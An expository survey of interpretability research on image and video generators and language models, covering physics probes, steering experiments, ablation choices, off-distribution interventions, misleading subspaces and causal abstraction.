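Video generators have to keep objects moving consistently, so they may represent physical quantities such as speed. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish possible from impossible events, such as an object vanishing. On the video model WAN-1.3B, the probes were right 81% of the time on average, while probes on the autoencoder's latents performed at chance. Esmati and colleagues then added random noise to the output of one block at a time. The probes worked best around block 22 of 30, but noise reduced plausibility most around blocks 3 to 5.

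They infer that the model establishes physical structure early, but that this structure becomes easy to read only later. But noise in an early block also corrupts the input to every later block, so early blocks could look important regardless of what they compute. The plausibility score also came from the probes themselves.

Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, used a more specific intervention. They rendered simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying balls, added noise, and trained probes on the activations of three image-to-video transformers. They also trained probes on the model's input, a control the Stable Diffusion study lacked. The probes predicted gravity poorly from the input, even without noise, but predicted it from Wan 2.1's activations with an R² of 0.92 (1 is perfect). With shuffled labels, the probes performed at chance.

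To test causation, they chose 52 starting noises from which the model draws a ball rolling left. During the first quarter of denoising, they rotated one block's activations partway toward the probe's direction for rightward motion. They compared this with a prompt that asks for rightward motion and with pushing the activations in the opposite direction.

| Model | Pushed right, rolls right | Prompted right, rolls right | Pushed left, rolls right | Pushed left, still rolls left |
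| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wan 2.1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 77% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 35% | 1.7% | 0% | 50% |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 31% | 4% | 0% | 33% |

The reversed push is a better control than no push because it disturbs the network about as much as the original push. The last column shows how large that disturbance is. In Open-Sora, two thirds of the balls pushed left, the way they were already rolling, no longer had a clear leftward path. None of them rolled right, so disruption alone does not explain the reversals.

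The probes that read physics most accurately did not work for editing it. Kneifl and colleagues read speed and gravity accurately by averaging activations over the tokens around the ball. In Wan 2.1 and CogVideoX, the directions of such probes also carried over to new backgrounds, objects and camera angles after a simple rescaling. But adding a single averaged direction to all tokens ruined the video before it reversed the ball's motion. The successful edits used a separate vector for each token, about 33,000 of them in Wan 2.1. These vectors can specify where the ball should be in each frame, so the edit may impose a path instead of changing a variable for direction. Kneifl and colleagues have not yet managed to steer speed or gravity.

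## When an intervention shows that a factor is represented

Edits to trees, smiles and depth, like the edits that reversed a rolling ball, may have changed something other than the factor itself. Six tests can reduce this doubt, each by ruling out a different alternative to the claim that the altered component represents the factor.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Rival explanation it rules out |
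| --- | --- | --- |
| Random control | makes an equally large change to random units or directions | any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| Selectivity | measures other factors before and after | the component carries something broader or several factors at once |
| Removal | ablates the component as well as inserting it | the component can produce the factor but normally plays no part in it |
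| Natural values | uses only values that the model itself produces | the effect depends on an off-distribution state |
| New contexts | predicts the result in images not used to find the component | the search fitted peculiarities of its examples |
| Mediation | copies the component's value between images that differ in the factor | the factor normally reaches the image by another route |

### Fair controls

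A fair random control matches the intervention both in the length of the change and in how unusual the change is for that layer. Suppose that a layer's activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 0.1 along another. A step of length 1 is a tenth of a standard deviation along the first direction but ten standard deviations along the second. The step along the second direction could garble the image even if that direction has nothing to do with the factor.

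*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) includes a well-matched control in a study of a language model's stated confidence in its answers. Copying activations at one position in the text recovered 24.3% of the stated confidence, while doing the same at the next position recovered none (−1.4%). General disruption can't explain the difference, because the activations at both positions were equally close to their undisturbed values.

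If a direction was found by gradient descent, comparing it with random directions is too weak a control, because the search had many chances to find something that works. A better control repeats the whole search where it should fail, for example on a network with random weights or for a nonsensical factor. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the real factor is only weak evidence that the network represents that factor.

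Selectivity is hard to judge because changing one factor in a real scene can change others. Switching on the window units in the kitchen generator also brightens the tabletop, as a real window would, so the brightening isn't evidence against a window variable. If the same units also added curtains, that would be evidence against one, because windows often come with curtains but don't cause them.

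### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

An ablation needs a replacement value, and the choice affects what the experiment measures. There are three common choices for a unit r:

- zero ablation sets r to 0
- mean ablation sets r to its average over many images
- resampled ablation sets r to its value in another, randomly chosen image

An intervention on a direction n of length 1 replaces the projection n·h of the activations h with a value q, which is zero, the average projection, or the projection in another image. The altered activations are h + (q − n·h)n.

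Suppose a unit's activation r is 4 in images without trees and 6 in images with trees, and half of all images have trees. The later layers draw an amount of tree equal to (r − 4)/2, which is 0 or 1, and they add blotches if r falls below 2. Zero ablation sets r to 0, which never occurs in ordinary images, so it removes the trees but also adds blotches. Mean ablation sets r to 5, which also never occurs, and puts half the usual amount of tree in every image. Resampled ablation uses only the values 4 and 6, so each image looks normal.

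The average amount of tree is 0.5 both before and after resampling, so counting tree pixels over the whole sample would miss the effect. Detecting it requires comparing each altered image with its original, which shows that the trees no longer appear in the same images as before.

Zero is a sensible replacement value for a unit that is inactive in most images. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) also mentions optimal ablation, which uses the value that causes the least distortion.

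Whatever value an ablation sets a unit to, a backup route can hide the unit's causal role. Suppose that two units are both 1 in images with trees, and that the larger of the two determines how much tree the later layers draw. Ablating either unit alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes every tree. Some backups are inactive until another component fails. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cite such behaviour in language models as a reason ablation can miss components that matter.

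If inserting a unit adds trees but ablating it changes nothing, the unit could cause trees but have a backup, or it could be dormant, like unit c in the toy generator. Copying the unit's value from an ordinary image with trees into one without them distinguishes these cases. A unit with a backup has a high value in images with trees, so copying that value adds a tree. Unit c is 0 in both images, so copying its value changes nothing.

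### States the model would not reach

Activation values that each occur naturally can still combine into an unnatural state. Suppose the activations for one class of image fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that enough copying of single coordinates produces such states for any shape other than a box aligned with the units. They also found that three common methods, including reconstruction with sparse autoencoders, produced activations outside the natural distribution in language models.

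Moving activations outside their usual distribution is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then adding v has no effect on anything that follows. The change is harmful when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, because the network may then give the expected answer by a mechanism it never normally uses. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim being made. The mechanism matters to someone studying how the model draws smiles, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to add a smile to an image.

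To see whether such cases can be detected, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions with the pathways on and off, and could identify exactly which successes depended on one.

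In a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation failed to identify the false successes. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, so the false successes were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. The matched control in the confidence study therefore rules out general disruption but not a hidden pathway.

A better detector uses activity later in the network. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while keeping every later neuron within its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This method scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination of their activations was abnormal.

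The same check would suit image generators. One could activate the door units, keep every unit in later layers within the range it has in ordinary images with doors, and see whether the door still appears.

### Modular groups of units

The study by Besserve and colleagues gives a precise condition under which mixing values from two images is safe. Let V_E be the set of states that a group of units E can take, V_R the set of states that the rest of the layer can take, and V the set of states of the whole layer. The group is modular if

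V = V_E × V_R

which means that every state of the group occurs with every state of the rest. Suppose that a group of hair units has the states "short" and "long", and the remaining units have the states "man" and "woman". If all four combinations occur, swapping the hair between any two images gives a state that the generator already produces. If long hair never occurs with a man's face, the swap can create an off-distribution state even though both halves are natural.

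Besserve and colleagues call an intervention faithful if the original generator could have produced the resulting image. They prove that any change to a modular group is faithful as long as the group stays within its normal states.

Exact modularity is unlikely in a GAN, because all the units in a layer depend on the same latent code. If the code has 128 numbers, the layer's possible states form a set with at most 128 dimensions. If the hair units and the remaining units can each vary in 100 independent ways, the full set of combinations would have 200 dimensions, so most of those combinations cannot occur.

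Approximate modularity can still be useful. Besserve and colleagues grouped the channels of a variational autoencoder trained on celebrity faces by the parts of the image they affect. The grouping was stable with three groups, which corresponded to background, face and hair. Two clusterings of partly different sets of channels agreed on more than 90% of the channels they shared, but agreement dropped considerably with four groups. Replacing the face group's values with those from a second image changed the facial features and kept the hair.

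Besserve and colleagues mixed images of a koala and a teddy bear in BigGAN and got a teddy bear in a tree. BigGAN may never generate such an image by itself, in which case the intervention was not faithful. They accept that unfaithful interventions may extrapolate to new images as well as cause artifacts. The hybrids that best demonstrate independent control may therefore be the least informative about how the model normally generates images.

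Finding a modular group of channels also doesn't identify a single factor. The channels in the hair group affect the same region, but together they may control colour, length and hats.

### Measuring mediation

A mediation test measures how much of the natural difference between two images passes through a component. Let F(z) be the amount of the factor in the image from code z, and let F(z, u′) be the amount when component u takes its value from another code z′. The share that passes through u is

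[F(z, u′) − F(z)] / [F(z′) − F(z)]

If trees cover 10% of one image and 50% of the other, and copying the tree units from the second image into the first raises its tree cover to 40%, the copy closes 30 of the 40 percentage points between them, a share of 75%. Copying the units the other way should then lower the second image's tree cover from 50% to about 20%. If it falls much less, a backup is probably making up the difference.

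Haas and colleagues swapped the bottleneck activations of two portraits, which is a test of this kind for a whole layer. Applying the same idea to a single direction is riskier.

### A misleading subspace

In a simple example, the state is h = (c, m) and the output is y = m. In ordinary runs, c is +1 when the factor is present and −1 when it is absent, while m is always 0. No later layer uses c, and m is constant, so neither unit carries information about the factor to the output.

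Now copy the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 from the state (1, 0) into the state (−1, 0). The projections on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, which differ by √2. The patched state is

(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1 because the diagonal direction carries part of the difference in c into m. Copying both units in full would give (1, 0) and leave the output at 0.

Makelov and colleagues built a slightly larger example in which the output really does depend on the input. For an input x, the state is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. But copying the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from an input x′ gives

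((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. By the formula for mediation, 100% of the difference seems to pass through a direction that excludes the third unit.

Ablation doesn't reveal the mistake. Zeroing the projection on the diagonal gives (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 0 for every input, as it would be if the diagonal carried the signal. Mean and resampled ablation are equally misleading, because each also moves the second unit away from 0. The second unit's value exposes the mistake, because it is always 0 in ordinary runs. Copying the first two units in full also exposes it, because the output then stays at x.

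The same thing can happen in a trained network. When a sentence begins with Mary and John at a store and ends with John giving milk to someone, GPT-2 fills in "Mary". Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by gradient descent. They searched an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute little. Their score is the reduction in the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means the preference is gone, and a higher score means it is reversed.

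| What they copied from the other sentence | MLP layer | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| the same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| all activations | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. For the MLP layer, the disconnected part is whatever the layer's output matrix sends to zero. This matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. For the residual stream, the disconnected part is whatever the attention heads known to copy the name cannot read. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, and the one in the MLP layer fails both. DAS found an even stronger direction in the MLP layer after its weights were replaced with random ones, so the method's success there doesn't depend on anything the layer learned.

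The problem also affects weight edits, because a rank-one update reads along one direction and writes along another. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit can connect a disconnected direction to a dormant one. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing doesn't find the fact. The inverted reflections in the kitchen generator could have the same cause, since the search could vary both directions.

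Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in bottlenecks, which all the information must pass through. A layer of a plain GAN qualifies, but the middle of a U-Net does not, because skip connections bypass it. Even a true bottleneck can contain a misleading direction. In their example, all the information passes through the three units, and the misleading direction lies in the space of those units' activations.

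### The reply and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that these directions are facts about how networks distribute information, not illusions. They apply the same test, removing the disconnected part, to the third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. For x = 1 and x′ = 5, copying that unit changes the output from 1 to 5. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part (0, −0.4, 0.8) and a connected part (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along the connected part alone changes the output only to 1.8, so the test would reject a sound direction.

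The calculation depends on the length of the connected part, which is shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues use it at that length, and the misleading diagonal then keeps 40% of its effect while the true carrier keeps only 20%. After rescaling to length 1, the connected parts of both directions change the output all the way to 5, so the test accepts both. In this example, the test can't identify the true carrier with or without rescaling.

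Wu and colleagues argue more generally that ordinary activations usually vary partly along disconnected directions, so a sound direction may have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues show that a rotation of the three units makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that real networks have meaningful boundaries, such as those between attention heads and MLP layers, and that one shouldn't rotate across them.

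The two groups also disagree about the evidence from GPT-2. Copying the MLP direction made the model give the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components normally share such a signal, and that three components with effects this size would change the answer. In a second experiment on factual knowledge, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't work on any other facts. That criticism seems right, and it is the reason for testing directions in new contexts.

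Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the case in *Parasite Features* without relying on disconnected directions. They searched a language model for a feature that makes the verb plural if the subject is a woman and singular if it is a man. No competent model of English should have this feature, but their search found a way to control the verb by copying the subject's gender. The search had linked a direction that distinguishes men from women to an unrelated direction that controls the verb.

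Sutter and colleagues found the same pattern in a case that looks more reasonable. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one, and without the carry they would get 81 instead of 91. In the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found a plane through which they could remove or add the carry. Ablating the whole plane lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while ablating random planes left it at 99.12% on average. The model hardly needs the plane for addition, even though intervening on it controls the carry. The researchers acknowledge that a backup mechanism could also explain the small drop.

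They also suggest a visual check of where sentences lie in the plane. For the real rule that plural subjects take plural verbs, sentences with singular and plural subjects lie in different regions, and each region produces the matching verb. In the false cases, the two kinds of sentence are also separate, but both lie in a region where the difference doesn't change the output, and only the intervention moves them out of it. For a smile direction, one could measure how far apart ordinary smiling and neutral faces lie along it, then move a neutral face by that distance. If no smile appears, the direction probably isn't what makes ordinary faces smile.

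How often false directions turn up in practice is unclear. Liu and Chen planted pathways that pushed neurons out of their normal range, and 81–100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task then relied mainly on those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on verb agreement when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to be genuine. These counts miss pathways that keep every neuron in range. Nobody has made a similar count for an image generator.

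### Many explanations for one network

Even flawless interventions may leave more than one explanation possible. Researchers often use causal abstraction to compare a network with a simple algorithm. They match each variable of the algorithm to part of the network's activations, change both in the same way, and check whether the outputs agree. The share of cases where they agree is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

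Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, applied this to networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", with different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly, each in several places. Several subnetworks also reproduced the output exactly, and each had more than one consistent interpretation.

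Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved a stronger result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). If the mapping between algorithm and network can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for it. The proof resembles the way one can build a perfect tree detector for any layer of a GAN. Activations usually determine the input, so a sufficiently powerful mapping can recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and choose activations that lead to the right output.

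This also happens in practice. In a task like the one with Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% accuracy with language models that had random weights and could not do the task. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Restricting the mapping therefore makes the test informative. However, there is no agreed rule for how simple the mapping must be, and the false gender feature needed only a linear one.

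*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary but not sufficient condition. For image generators, this is another reason to give more weight to interventions that allow few choices, such as setting 20 units to fixed values.

### What "represents" should require

Some researchers regard control as enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, states the usual rule that if the prediction shifts, the patched activation is causally responsible. Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic standard, under which an explanation only has to predict behaviour or allow people to change it. This standard is right for image editing, where any explanation that works will do, so having several is not a problem. But it is too weak a standard for representation, since it would mean that unit c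 represents trees and that a language model has a rule that women take plural verbs.

A stricter view also requires that the model use the component when it generates ordinary images. Makelov and colleagues and the *Parasite Features* experiments both support this requirement. The main difficulty is testing it in practice, because backup routes can make a used component look unused. The result also depends on which images count as ordinary. A unit that stays at zero in 10,000 church images may still draw something in one church image in a million.

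The most demanding view is that the model must also use a representation in its wider computation. A direction that only produces watermark text would pass the test of ordinary use but fail this one. Window units would pass, because the generator also draws reflections that depend on them. A tree variable would pass if the generator also used it to determine which walls to hide or where a door can go. This view is closer to what people mean when they say that a model understands a scene. But it implies that a generator cannot represent a simple factor that affects nothing else in the picture, which seems too strict for something like the colour of a car.

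The disagreement is partly empirical, because the views lead to different predictions. If a component only lets us control the picture, there is little reason to expect it to explain the model's ordinary mistakes. If the model uses the component, errors in it should cause errors in the picture. If other parts of the scene depend on the component, changing it should also change those parts in sensible ways.

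### Six cases compared

The table shows how well the main examples meet the six tests. "Yes" means researchers measured a clear result over many images. "Partly" means they have only examples, a mixed result or an incomplete version of the test.

Ablating random units was a control for the artifact units, but not for the tree or door units. Random shifts of the bottleneck left faces realistic, but nobody scored them for smiles. The eyeglasses direction gets a failing grade for selectivity because it changes the gender score more than the eyeglasses score. Its values count as natural only for small steps, which stay among codes that the generator often receives. Moving a whole depth map also moves the outlines of objects, so that edit is only partly selective. The grades for the reflection rule refer to the unedited generator, where switching the window units changes the tabletop.

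| Case | Random control | Selectivity | Removal | Natural values | New contexts | Mediation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree units in a church generator | not run | partly | yes | partly | yes | not run |
| Door insertion on buildings | not run | partly | partly | partly | yes | not run |
| Eyeglasses direction in a face GAN | not run | no | partly | partly | yes | not run |
| Reflection rule in a kitchen generator | not run | not run | partly | partly | partly | not run |
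| Smile direction in h-space | partly | partly | partly | not run | yes | not run |
| Depth in Stable Diffusion | not run | partly | not run | not run | yes | not run |
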